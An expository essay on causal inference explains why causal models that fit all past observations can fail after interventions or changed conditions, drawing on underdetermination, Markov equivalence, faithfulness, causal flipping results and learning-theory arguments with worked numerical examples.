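# Why Causal Models That Fit Past Observations Fail in New Settings

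## How can a causal model fit every observation and still be wrong?

A causal model describes which things influence which, and how, so that one can predict what would happen if someone changed something. A doctor uses one to choose a drug, for example. People and computer programs build causal models from limited observations, which usually fit more than one model. A learner can therefore adopt a model that fits everything seen so far but gives wrong predictions once circumstances change.

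A causal model can fit every observation and still be wrong because the available evidence can be compatible with more than one hypothesis. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Other fields have their own names for closely related problems. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026), a paper on modelling in biology, mentions "equifinality" in hydrology and the "Rashomon effect" in machine learning, among others.

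### The parts of a causal model

In a causal model, variables stand for things that can vary, such as the setting of a knob. Arrows run from each cause to its direct effects, and an equation gives each effect's value in terms of its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected and zero if not. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

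An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system alone. Somebody who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match intervenes on the flame. To represent a low flame produced this way, we replace the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level don't change. Setting X to x is usually written do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X has that value. A low flame is normally evidence that somebody turned the knob down, but it is no evidence about the knob when an intervention produced it.

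Many causes only make their effects more probable. For variables that are either on or off, *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) uses a common rule in which a variable with k active causes comes on with probability 1 − (1 − w_B)(1 − w_S)^k, where w_S is the strength of each cause and w_B is the combined strength of everything outside the model. If w_B is 0.1 and w_S is 0.8, one active cause gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed states of all variables that nobody set by hand, across all observations, gives the probability that the model assigns to the whole record. A model fits when this probability is at least as high as that of the best competing models. Where nothing is random, a model fits when it contradicts none of the observations.

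The rivals come from the learner's hypothesis space, the set of causal models the learner can consider. This set grows quickly with the number of variables. Bramley and colleagues count 25 possible arrangements of arrows without loops among three variables, 543 among four and 29,281 among five. Prior knowledge keeps the number manageable, which *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates with Edmond Halley. Comets had appeared in 1531, 1607 and 1682 on very similar paths, and Newton's physics left Halley with two hypotheses, either three comets on parabolas or one comet returning on an ellipse. He chose the single comet and correctly predicted its return in 1758. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that a learner with the wrong general theory may reason correctly from extensive experience and still end up with false beliefs about a new system.

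If several models in the space fit the data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the learner chooses. This is called the learner's inductive bias. A learner needs such a bias because without one it would have no grounds for predicting anything it had not already observed.

### A machine with three objects

Psychologists often study causal learning with a machine that switches on when certain objects are placed on it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested adults and language models on a version with four objects. They had to find out which objects were active and whether the machine needed any one of the active objects or all of them. A version with three objects, A, B and C, is small enough to work through by hand.

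Suppose that at least one object is active. Under a disjunctive rule (OR) the machine lights if any active object is on it, and under a conjunctive rule (AND) it lights only if all of them are. If just one object is active, the two rules come to the same thing, so there are three single-cause hypotheses. Three pairs with two rules each give six more, and the full trio gives two. That makes 11 distinct hypotheses. (Samiei and colleagues use the formula 2^(N+1), which gives 16 for three objects, because it counts each single cause twice and includes two cases in which no object is active.)

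The learner puts A and B on the machine together, and it lights. This eliminates C as the only cause and every conjunctive rule that requires C. Seven hypotheses remain: A, B, A-or-B, A-and-B, A-or-C, B-or-C, and A-or-B-or-C. Next the learner tries C alone, and the machine stays dark. This eliminates the three disjunctive rules that include C, leaving four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | A and B together (seen) | C alone (seen) | A alone (not tried) | B alone (not tried) |
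|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is active | lights | dark | lights | dark |
| Only B is active | lights | dark | dark | lights |
| A-or-B | lights | dark | lights | lights |
| A-and-B | lights | dark | dark | dark |

All four fit perfectly, but each makes a different pair of predictions for A alone and B alone. Which one a learner adopts depends on the learner's inductive bias, including the order in which the learner tries them. A learner who has settled on A expects the machine to light for A alone, but it will stay dark if the truth is A-and-B.

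Repeating the old tests, however many times, would not have revealed the mistake. There are eight ways to load the machine, counting the empty one, and the four hypotheses give identical predictions for half of them: nothing, C alone, A with B, and all three objects. Their predictions differ only when A or B is on the machine without the other. For this learner, such a load is a new setting, meaning circumstances that differ from those in which it acquired its model. The difference here is an untried combination, while in other cases it is an intervention or a changed background condition.

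### Wrong structure, chance patterns and missing conditions

The learner who adopts A when the truth is A-and-B has the wrong structure. A familiar example of this problem is that places with more storks tend to have more births. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) describes three causal models that would explain this. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might influence both. Without further assumptions, we can't tell which model is right by counting storks and births, no matter how many we count. The models differ on what would happen to the birth rate if someone released a few thousand storks.

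A model can also get the strengths of causal effects wrong even when all its arrows are right. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) simulated an epidemic in which infected people transmit a disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. For example, infections grow at 0.2 a day if the transmission rate is 0.3 a day and people are infectious for 10 days, or if the rate is 1.2 and they are infectious for one day. Under the standard equations, however, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fitted models whose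 peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Their fitting procedure's forecast depended on an arbitrary choice, the value of D at which it started its search.

Small samples produce a different kind of error, in which the learner mistakes a chance pattern for structure. Small schools are common among the best performers because small samples are more prone to extreme scores, according to Washington Monthly's *Why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013), which draws on work by the researchers Wainer and Zwerling. Two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads one time in four, while ten tosses all come up heads about one time in a thousand. A school with few pupils is like the short run of tosses, so small schools are also common among the worst performers. A learner who looked only at the best schools could wrongly conclude that smallness helps. The same error could occur with the three-object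 machine if a loose contact happened to close once while C was there.

A causal model can also fit every observation because the relation it describes is real where the learner found it, but depends on a background condition that is missing elsewhere. A cook at sea level knows how long to boil an egg, and that time works at every breakfast there. According to Colorado State University Extension's *High Elevation Food Preparation* (2023), a "3-minute" egg may take 5 minutes at 5,000 feet, where water boils at 203 °F instead of 212 °F. Oven temperatures do not change with altitude, so sea-level instructions for roasting still work. The move to a higher altitude affects only the relations that depend on the missing condition. Every causal model relies on some background conditions that it leaves out. The equations for the gas grill do not include oxygen, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy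 notes that they assume there is enough of it to sustain a flame.

The egg rule arguably has the wrong structure too, since it leaves out air pressure. But at sea level, the rule that more minutes make a firmer egg holds however the cook varies the boiling time. The learner who thinks the machine needs only A, when it needs both A and B, makes a wrong prediction about that same machine as soon as somebody takes B away.

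### How this differs from overfitting

Overfitting is a special case of mistaking chance patterns for real structure. A flexible model fits the chance patterns in its training data, so it does well on those data but badly on new data of the same kind. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish overfitting from what they call a shortcut, a rule that works on new data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically.

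Researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared in other positions, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned to sort by position. This failure differs from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in its sample and a larger sample tends to fix the problem. Here the link between shape and position held in every picture with that layout, so more of them would only have confirmed the rule. The network was sorting pictures, not modeling causes, but the same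 distinction applies to causal models.

### Why more data of the same kind can miss the fault

The usual way to check a learned model is to hold back a random part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and see how well it predicts the part held back. *Quantitative probing* (2022), a paper on validating causal models, states that this check assumes every future case will come from the same distribution as the existing data. When that assumption holds, the check is a good one, and it is well suited to exposing chance patterns, which tend not to recur in the held-back data. An intervention violates the assumption because it changes the process that generates the data. A change in background conditions, such as altitude, also violates it, so testing a model on held-back data about eggs cooked at sea level can't show whether it will work in Colorado.

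Kraus (2026), in *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, simulated tests of a plate whose stiffness and resistance to damage depend on temperature and moisture. In one series, the plate was exposed to a natural climate where warm air is dry, so temperature and moisture had a correlation of −0.998. In another, a simulated climate chamber intervened by setting the two independently. Models from the first series attributed some of moisture's effects to temperature. Their error averaged only 3.6% in a hot, dry climate, which followed the pattern of the first series, and Kraus remarks that an engineer who checked them there would have accepted them. In a hot, humid climate, their error averaged 16.9% and reached 41.5%. The climate-chamber models stayed within 3.2% in both climates, partly because the effects of temperature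 and moisture do not interact in the simulated material.

The estimates for thermal expansion and moisture swelling show how such a fault stays hidden. Under the natural climate, the estimated size of each effect varied widely from run to run, but their combined effect when warm conditions are always dry was estimated at −0.19, close to the true value of −0.20. The data determined the climate's overall effect on the plate but not how much each variable contributed. Kraus's case is also close to the border between wrong structure and too little information. With noise-free measurements, the slight departures from perfect correlation were enough to identify the right structure, but with realistic noise, the natural-climate data failed to identify it in all ten runs.

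van Aalst and colleagues draw the general lesson that collecting further samples of the same kind sharpens the picture of what has been observed, but gives no reason to prefer one model to another if both predict exactly that picture. In their own simulation there was not even a tie, because the wrong model fitted better. A drug lowered blood pressure, and the task was to estimate its effect from records of patients. One of the recorded variables had no influence on either dose or pressure, but it shared unobserved causes with both. Such a variable helps in guessing the pressure of a patient whose record one is reading, and it distorts the estimated effect of the dose. The set of inputs that included it gave the closest fit of all those compared. It also predicted that raising the dose would raise the patient's blood pressure.

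## Why can observations not settle which causal model is right?

Suppose researchers ask a very large number of people whether they take a daily walk (X = 1 if they do) and whether they sleep well (Y = 1 if they do). Half of them walk. Among the walkers, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of the others. Walking might improve sleep, good sleep might give people the energy to walk, or a job with regular hours, which the researchers didn't ask about, might encourage both.

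All three models can produce these figures. If walking affects sleep, half the people walk, and 80% of walkers sleep well, as do 20% of everyone else. If sleep affects walking, half the people sleep well, and 80% of good sleepers walk, as do 20% of bad sleepers. If the job drives both, half the people have regular hours. All of them walk and nobody else does, and 80% of them sleep well, compared with 20% of everyone else. In each case, 40% of people walk and sleep well, 40% do neither, 10% only walk, and 10% only sleep well. As with the storks and births, a bigger survey would not show which model is right.

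They disagree about what would happen if somebody got everyone to walk, which is the intervention do(X = 1).

| Model | Share of good sleepers among people who already walk | Share of good sleepers under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking affects sleep | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sleep affects walking | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A hidden cause drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If walking has no effect on sleep, half the population will sleep well, as before. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) note in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that the standard procedures for learning causes from observations return "no conclusion" when given only two variables that are statistically dependent on each other.

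### What a third variable adds

With three or more variables, observations can sometimes determine the direction of an arrow. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are independent given a third variable when this holds among cases that have the same value of the third. The Markov condition links arrows to data. Under this condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes.

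Suppose the gas grill's parts are a little unreliable, so that the knob only roughly determines the gas level and the gas level only roughly determines the flame. Someone who already knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame by looking at the knob. The same would be true if the arrows ran backwards, from flame to gas to knob, or if the gas level influenced both the knob and the flame. All three models imply this independence and no other, so no one can tell them apart by observing the grill.

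Observations can, however, reveal which way the arrows point when two of them meet at the same variable. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a bell rings if at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but they become dependent once we know the bell has rung. The second coin then has a 2/3 chance of being heads, which rises to 1 if the first is tails. A chain running through the bell cannot produce this pattern, nor can a model in which the bell influences both coins, so the arrows must point at the bell.

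In 1991, the computer scientists Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl turned this into a general rule, which *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2010) restates. Two loop-free models imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, regardless of the arrows' direction, and have the same unshielded collisions. An unshielded collision is a place where arrows from two variables meet at a third and no arrow joins the first two. Models that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent.

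For three variables, the rule sorts the 25 possible arrangements of arrows into 11 groups of equivalent models. Only four arrangements have a group to themselves, the one with no arrows and the three with an unshielded collision. If any of the other 21 is true, even unlimited data about independences cannot rule out every alternative.

The number of models that fit the observations equally well depends on the shape of the true model. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives the example of a chain of 50 variables with no collisions, which has 50 equivalent versions, one for each variable that could be the source of all the others. The random networks that researchers usually use to test their algorithms have much smaller groups of equivalent models. A collision can also settle the direction of arrows further along. If W and X both point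 at Y, and Z is linked to Y but not to W or X, then the arrow must run from Y to Z, because an arrow from Z to Y would create another collision.

### What faithfulness adds

Even identifying the group of equivalent models requires a further assumption. The Markov condition lets us infer independences from missing arrows, but learning a model from data requires the reverse inference. A model with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it can reproduce any pattern. If two of its variables turn out to be independent, someone defending the model can always say that the connections between them happen to cancel out.

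Robins and colleagues work through such a case. Let X be the number of cigarettes someone smokes, Y a later measure of disease, and Z an unrecorded common cause. All three are scaled to have variance 1, and their equations are X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise. The correlation between smoking and disease is then b + ac. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, it is exactly zero, so smoking and disease are uncorrelated in the records even though smoking has a large effect on disease in this model.

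Faithfulness is the assumption that this does not happen. Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, calls a distribution faithful to a graph if the graph entails exactly the independences that hold in the distribution, so none of them is a coincidence of parameter values. If there are no hidden common causes, faithfulness makes it possible to identify the group of models equivalent to the true one from unlimited data. If there are hidden causes, faithfulness still allows some causal conclusions. For example, zero correlation between smoking and disease would show that smoking does not cause the disease.

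The usual defence of this assumption is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. If a, b and c were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that b = −ac exactly would be zero. But not every system gets its values at random. A thermostat, for example, is built to cancel the effect of the weather on the indoor temperature. Another example is a staircase light with a switch at each end. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, although both control it.

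Sampling error can also make data look unfaithful when the true network is faithful. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes a faithful network that can produce a sample in which a cause and its effect appear exactly independent.

Kugler and colleagues object instead that researchers favor faithfulness largely by convention. They compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which replaces independence with zero correlation after a linear adjustment for other variables and also identifies the group of equivalent models. Neither assumption implies the other, and neither is testable. The argument that cancellations are rare was first made for linear Gaussian models (linear models whose noise follows a bell curve), where the two assumptions coincide. Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason to treat faithfulness as the foundation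 of the field and covariance-faithfulness as a curiosity.

### Why no sample size is large enough

Even if exact cancellation has probability zero, near-cancellation does not, and the two are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. If c in the smoking example is −0.79 instead of −0.8, the distribution is faithful, and the correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.711 = 0.009. Chance moves a sample correlation by about 1/√n in a sample of n people, so it takes roughly 50,000 people for a correlation of 0.009 to be twice the size of the noise. With c = −0.799 it takes about five million, although the effect of smoking is still 0.72.

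Robins and colleagues proved that no statistical method can solve this problem. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each possible truth, its chance of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size keeps that chance low for all possible truths at once, leaving aside effects smaller than some chosen size. Only a uniformly consistent method lets a researcher say in advance how much data would be enough. When hidden common causes are possible, faithfulness allows pointwise consistent tests of a causal effect, but not uniformly consistent ones. For any sample size, there is a faithful model with a large effect whose data look like no effect. The result does not apply to randomized experiments, because the experimenter, rather than the hidden cause, decides who gets X.

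One response is to assume strong faithfulness, which rules out near-cancellations as well by requiring every dependence that the graph implies to exceed some threshold. But Uhler and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, showed that this can be quite restrictive even with three variables. The models it excludes take up real volume in the space of possible models, and Kugler and colleagues note that this volume grows rapidly as variables and arrows are added. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, proposed a weaker version that restricts near-cancellation only among three variables that are all linked to one another. Either assumption gives a researcher a guarantee, but the data cannot show that the assumption is true.

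### Conclusions that reverse as data accumulate

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson proved that a method need not get steadily closer to the truth. Their causal flipping theorem concerns how X and Y are connected, with four possible answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, they are linked in a direction that the independences leave open, or there is no direct link. The theorem assumes that the method is pointwise consistent and that the truth might be any linear Gaussian network or any network of discrete variables. It holds even if there are no hidden causes and the researcher assumes faithfulness. If k variables currently seem unconnected to everything else, then there is a possible truth, as close as you like to the current best guess, under which the method will at least k times abandon a conclusion it was almost certain to output.

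The proof works because when two possible causal models are close enough, samples of a given size from one look almost the same as samples from the other, so any method will respond to both in almost the same way. The following example uses four standardized variables.

Suppose first that W and X are independent causes of Y, and Z is unconnected to the rest. W and X collide at Y, so the correct answer is "X causes Y". A consistent method must give this answer with high probability once the sample is large enough. Say 1,000 observations are enough.

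Now suppose that Y really causes X. W raises Y by 0.6 per unit and Y raises X by 0.5 per unit, but W also lowers X directly by 0.299. W's total effect on X is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.299 = 0.001. Z also raises X by 0.001. If we choose the effect strengths in the original model to match, the two models differ in only two correlations, each by 0.001. In 1,000 observations, a correlation varies by about 0.03 by chance, thirty times as much. So the method will wrongly output "X causes Y" with nearly the same high probability as under the original model.

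With a hundred million observations, both faint correlations become detectable. W and X are now linked, so their meeting at Y no longer counts as an unshielded collision and no longer determines the direction of the arrow between X and Y. Z correlates with X but not with Y, so Z and Y must collide at X. A consistent method therefore has to switch to "Y causes X".

A fifth variable that seems unconnected to the others can reverse the arrow between X and Y again. If weak links are added among the first four variables until every pair is connected, the arrow can point either way without changing any independence relation. If the fifth variable also has a very weak effect on Y, it collides with X there, which reverses the arrow. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson remark that in practice there are always more unmeasured variables with no noticeable connection to those under study, so such reversals could continue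 essentially without end.

A strong connection between X and Y does not prevent this error. In a randomized trial, a researcher who finds no effect in a large sample can conclude that any effect is small. Here the overlooked links were tiny, but overlooking them reversed the direction of a substantial link. The mistaken model predicts that raising X by one unit raises Y by about a third of a unit, when in fact it has no effect on Y.

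Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also simulated the problem, using a linear Gaussian network in which X causes Y. They drew samples of increasing size and ran four published algorithms, PC, CPC, FCI and GES, 100 times at each size. As the samples grew, PC, CPC and FCI tended to output the correct arrow, then the reversed one, then the correct one again. GES stopped outputting the correct arrow but tended not to output the reversed one, until a slight change to the strengths in the network made it reverse the arrow as well.

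PC and FCI had an extra, unjustified spike of confidence in the correct arrow at around 10,000 observations. In about a third of runs, PC's tests missed a dependence, and the algorithm inferred a collision from this, although the data fitted the opposite arrow equally well. CPC, which cross-checks such inferences, did not have this spike.

Robins and colleagues had shown that no sample size guarantees a reliable answer, but that could still mean that a method merely stays uncertain for a long time. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theorem goes further by showing that a method can give the right answer with high confidence, then switch to a wrong one with high confidence as data accumulate, before still more data correct it. They proved that some true causal models cause such reversals, not that these models are common, and the simulated network was designed to produce reversals. They propose judging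 methods by how few conclusions they retract, a standard they argue favors simple models, rather than giving up on learning causes from observations.

### Assumptions that fix the arrow

*Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (Shimizu et al., 2005) showed that observations are enough to determine the complete causal model, including the direction of each effect, if all effects are linear, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise is not Gaussian.

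For example, suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X + E, where E has the same distribution as X and is independent of it. Predicting Y from X leaves the remainder E, which is independent of X, as it should be if X is the cause. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the remainder X − Y/2. This remainder is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. It is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, so Y cannot be the cause in a linear model of this kind. If X and E were Gaussian, both directions would fit, because uncorrelated remainders would also be independent.

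This also stops the reversals. Genin and Mayo-Wilson (2020), in *Statistical decidability in linear, non-Gaussian models*, proved that for any error rate, however small, there is a consistent method whose chance of outputting the wrong direction stays below that rate at every sample size. The method outputs no direction until the signal is clear, and there is no way to know in advance how much data that will take. If hidden common causes are possible, reversals return without stronger assumptions about the noise.

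Kugler and colleagues tested DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm based on the non-Gaussian idea, on simulated networks of 50 variables with 1,000 observations. It performed worse as the noise approached the bell curve and failed when the noise was nearly Gaussian. The researchers know of no theory of how much data the algorithm needs for a given departure from Gaussian noise. In one comparison, DirectLiNGAM did worse than FLOP even though DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. FLOP is designed only to find the group of equivalent models, and in this test it picked one member at random. The groups were so small that picking at random did little harm. DirectLiNGAM did better than FLOP on chains, where the groups are large.

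The non-Gaussian result depends on assuming linearity and no hidden causes, so I would not call it a way of getting causes from data alone. Shimizu and colleagues themselves say that observational data can never fully prove a causal model valid. The result also doesn't help with the survey of walkers, where all three models match the entire distribution.

### Lin's defence of standard practice

In *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, the philosopher Hanti Lin (2019) accepts that the data may never settle which causal model is right and asks what a good method should do in that case. Lin compares two models of three yes-or-no variables, X, Y and Z. In the collision model, X and Z are independent causes of Y. In the triangle model, X influences both Y and Z, and Y influences Z.

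For certain probabilities, the triangle model's two routes from X to Z cancel. When X = 0, Y is 1 with probability 0.8, and Z is 1 with probability 7/8 if Y is 1 and never if Y is 0. The probability that Z = 1 is therefore 0.8 × 7/8 = 0.7. When X = 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.2, and Z is 1 with probability 1/2 if Y is 1 and 3/4 if Y is 0. The probability that Z = 1 is again 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. X and Z are therefore independent, and the collision model can reproduce the whole distribution. But forcing Y to be 0 would raise the chance of Z = 0 from 30% to 62.5% in the triangle model and leave it at 30% in the collision model.

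A method that is likely to choose correctly in one of these cases is equally likely to choose wrongly in the other. Standard methods choose the collision model, so they are wrong whenever the triangle model's routes cancel. The usual defense is that such cancellations are a negligible fraction of the possibilities. Lin objects that many other sets of errors would be just as negligible. For example, a perverse method could follow standard practice everywhere except at this one set of probabilities, where it chose the triangle model, and the usual defense doesn't explain why that method would be worse.

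Lin answers that we should aim for the best achievable kind of reliability. No method can converge to the truth in every possible case. But a method can converge almost everywhere within each causal hypothesis, do so stably, and leave no room for another method to converge in all the same cases and more. A method is stable if, wherever it converges, some sample size also works for all slightly different probabilities under the same causal structure. Lin proved that any method with all these properties must fail to converge to the truth on every cancelling triangle.

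Suppose, for contradiction, that a stable method converges to the triangle in a cancelling case. By stability, it also converges to the triangle for all triangle models with nearby probabilities. But a collision model can produce the same distribution as the cancelling case, and since the method converges almost everywhere, it must correctly output "collision" for some nearby collision model. Some triangle model has the same distribution as that collision model, so the method outputs "collision" there too. This contradicts stability, because that triangle model is one of the nearby ones for which the method must converge to the triangle. Lin and Zhang (2018) prove in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* a general version for any finite set of categorical variables.

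I think this is a better defence than the appeal to rarity, because it gives a reason to act as if faithfulness held without believing it. But it justifies a choice of method, while someone about to force Y to 0 wants to know whether this particular system is a cancelling triangle. If it is, the recommended method will keep giving the wrong answer however much data arrives. Lin's argument also depends on how he ranks long-run convergence. A decision-maker with one sample and one chance to act may care more about the size of the possible loss.

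### Can data alone yield causal structure?

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch is more optimistic about observations. In *Big Data* (2021), he defends what he calls variational induction, which descends from John Stuart Mill's methods. The method compares two cases with the same background. If a circumstance and a phenomenon are both present in one case and both absent in the other, and nothing else relevant differs, then the circumstance is causally relevant to the phenomenon. Pietsch holds that the most successful machine-learning algorithms do something close to this, which would explain why their results are useful. Canali and Ratti call his work the most systematic and rigorous case for the view that more data is generally better and can support high-quality causal inference.

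*Causal Inference from Big Data?* (Galli 2023) replies that the method faces the same underdetermination as every other method. Suppose that three things are always either all present or all absent. One may cause another, which causes the third, or one may cause both of the others, and the direction of causation may also differ. Even complete and error-free observations fit all of these models. Galli argues that adding variables tends to move the problem elsewhere.

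Galli also denies that predictive success is evidence of causal knowledge. She cites a study in which researchers used machine learning to predict how breast tumors would respond to chemotherapy, and confirmed the predictions on separate data. Suppose such an algorithm found three signaling pathways overactive in resistant tumors. Doctors could use this finding to spare some patients a useless treatment. But a pathway might drive the tumor's growth, accompany it, or result from it. Blocking the pathway would help only in the first case, and researchers would need experiments to determine which case applies.

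In *Big Data and Causation*, a 2026 reply, Pietsch accepts that several causal models can fit the same evidence. He argues that this is harmless because every causal claim is relative to a background, and the models that fit the evidence agree about what can be predicted and manipulated within that background. In his example, an observer at first sees Anna only outdoors, where she wears her raincoat exactly when the street is wet. The observer might think that the coat wets the street, but has to give up that idea after seeing her indoors without the coat while the street is wet. Pietsch says that further observations of this kind can separate the models, including ones that differ only in the direction of an arrow. He still maintains that causal models can be derived from observation statements alone.

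Pietsch is right on the narrow point. As long as the street gets wet only when it rains and Anna is always out in it, wet streets and raincoats go together under every model. But if somebody hoses down the street on a dry day, those background conditions no longer hold, and the models give different predictions about whether Anna will put on her coat. Pietsch's defence covers the circumstances in which the observations were made, while the worry about new settings concerns what happens when those circumstances change. He grants that a model extracted by machine learning may be good only for prediction, and that without an experiment it is much harder to ensure that nothing else relevant differs between the cases compared.

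## How does the order in which hypotheses are tried decide which one is adopted?

When several causal models fit equally well, a learner often adopts the first one it tries. Which model it tries first may depend on their order in a list, on how plausible each seemed beforehand, or on the model the learner already holds. In some widely used programs, it depends on the order of the columns in a data file.

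### Working down a list

In the simplest procedure, the learner goes through a fixed list of hypotheses in order and adopts the first one that is consistent with the data. When a new observation contradicts that hypothesis, the learner moves to the next one that is consistent with everything seen so far. Learning theorists call this identification by enumeration.

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a model of when learners of this kind succeed. Examples arrive one at a time and never stop, and the learner puts forward a hypothesis after each. Gold counted a learner as successful if it changes its hypothesis only finitely often and ends on a correct one (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*).

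Enumeration meets this standard if the true hypothesis is on the list and the data eventually contradict every false hypothesis ahead of it. If the true hypothesis is tenth, the learner reaches it after at most nine changes of hypothesis and then keeps it, because no observation can contradict it. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* includes Gold's result that the procedure works for any collection of computable functions that a program can list.

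Until the learner reaches the truth, however, it holds a false hypothesis that fits everything it has seen. It also gets no signal when it reaches the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

The machine with three objects lit with A and B together and stayed dark with C alone, which left four hypotheses: only A, only B, A-or-B, and A-and-B. One learner tries the single causes A, B and C first, then the OR rules, then the AND rules. It starts with A and keeps it for now, because neither result contradicts it. Another learner tries the AND rules first, starting with A-and-B, then the single causes, then the OR rules. It keeps A-and-B for the same reason.

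| Truth | Wrong predictions by the learner who holds A | Wrong predictions by the learner who holds A-and-B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is active | none | A alone |
| Only B is active | A alone, B alone | B alone |
| A-or-B | B alone | A alone, B alone |
| A-and-B | A alone | none |

Across the four possible truths, each learner gets four of eight predictions wrong. Any other order would give the same total, because the four hypotheses cover every combination of answers for A alone and B alone. One order can beat another on average only if some of these truths are more common than others.

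Further tests correct both learners. If the truth is A-and-B, the first learner tries A alone, sees the machine stay dark, and moves to B. It then tries B alone, sees the machine stay dark again, and eventually reaches A-and-B. The second learner has two similar surprises if the truth is A-or-B.

### When a learner can get stuck on the list

A bad order can keep a learner from the truth forever if the list of hypotheses is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose either all emeralds are green, or the emeralds examined are green up to some point and blue from then on. A learner who starts with "all green" succeeds in every case, because the first blue emerald reveals where the change comes. Another learner always expects the change to come at the next emerald. If all emeralds are green, this learner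 postpones the expected change by one emerald each time and never reaches "all green", because infinitely many hypotheses come before it.

A learner can also get stuck on a false hypothesis when the list is finite, if the data never contradict it. In the survey of walking and sleep, all three causal models predicted the same figures. A learner will therefore keep whichever model they try first, whether that is "walking affects sleep" or "sleep affects walking", however many people answer the survey.

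The kind of evidence matters too. Suppose the learner hears only about combinations that light the machine. If only A is active, every such combination contains A, so it would also light the machine under A-or-B. A learner who tries A-or-B before A will therefore never have to give it up. The learner can avoid this problem by trying more restrictive hypotheses first, with A-and-B before A, and A before A-or-B. Each false hypothesis tried before the true one will then fail to explain some combination that lights the machine.

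Gold showed that even this remedy has limits. His learners tried to identify a language, meaning a set of strings of symbols, and some of them saw only strings that belonged to it. Lange and colleagues report his proof that no method can learn all the possible languages from such examples if they include every finite set of strings and at least one infinite set.

Strictly speaking, no result contradicts a causal model with an element of chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case without probabilities. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite number of sightings is consistent with both hypotheses, because the learner can always count swans of the other color as exceptions. A learner who waits for a contradiction will therefore never change its mind. But a learner can succeed by responding to how well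 each hypothesis fits the sightings, switching whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other color.

### Prior probabilities as an order

Bayesian learners do this for all hypotheses at once. They start with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which expresses how plausible it is before the data arrive. They then multiply it by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For two hypotheses, this means that

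posterior odds = (probability of the data under the first ÷ probability of the data under the second) × prior odds.

If both hypotheses fit the observations equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A prior therefore ranks the hypotheses and also specifies how much more probable one is than another.

Suppose a learner gives prior weights of 4 to A, 4 to B, 2 to A-or-B and 1 to A-and-B. The first two tests rule out the other seven hypotheses, whatever their weights, and each of the remaining four gives the results a probability of 1. Dividing by the total of 11 gives posterior probabilities of 36% for A, 36% for B, 18% for A-or-B and 9% for A-and-B. These percentages come entirely from the prior, so a learner who started with the weights of A and A-and-B swapped would give A 9% and A-and-B 36% after the same tests.

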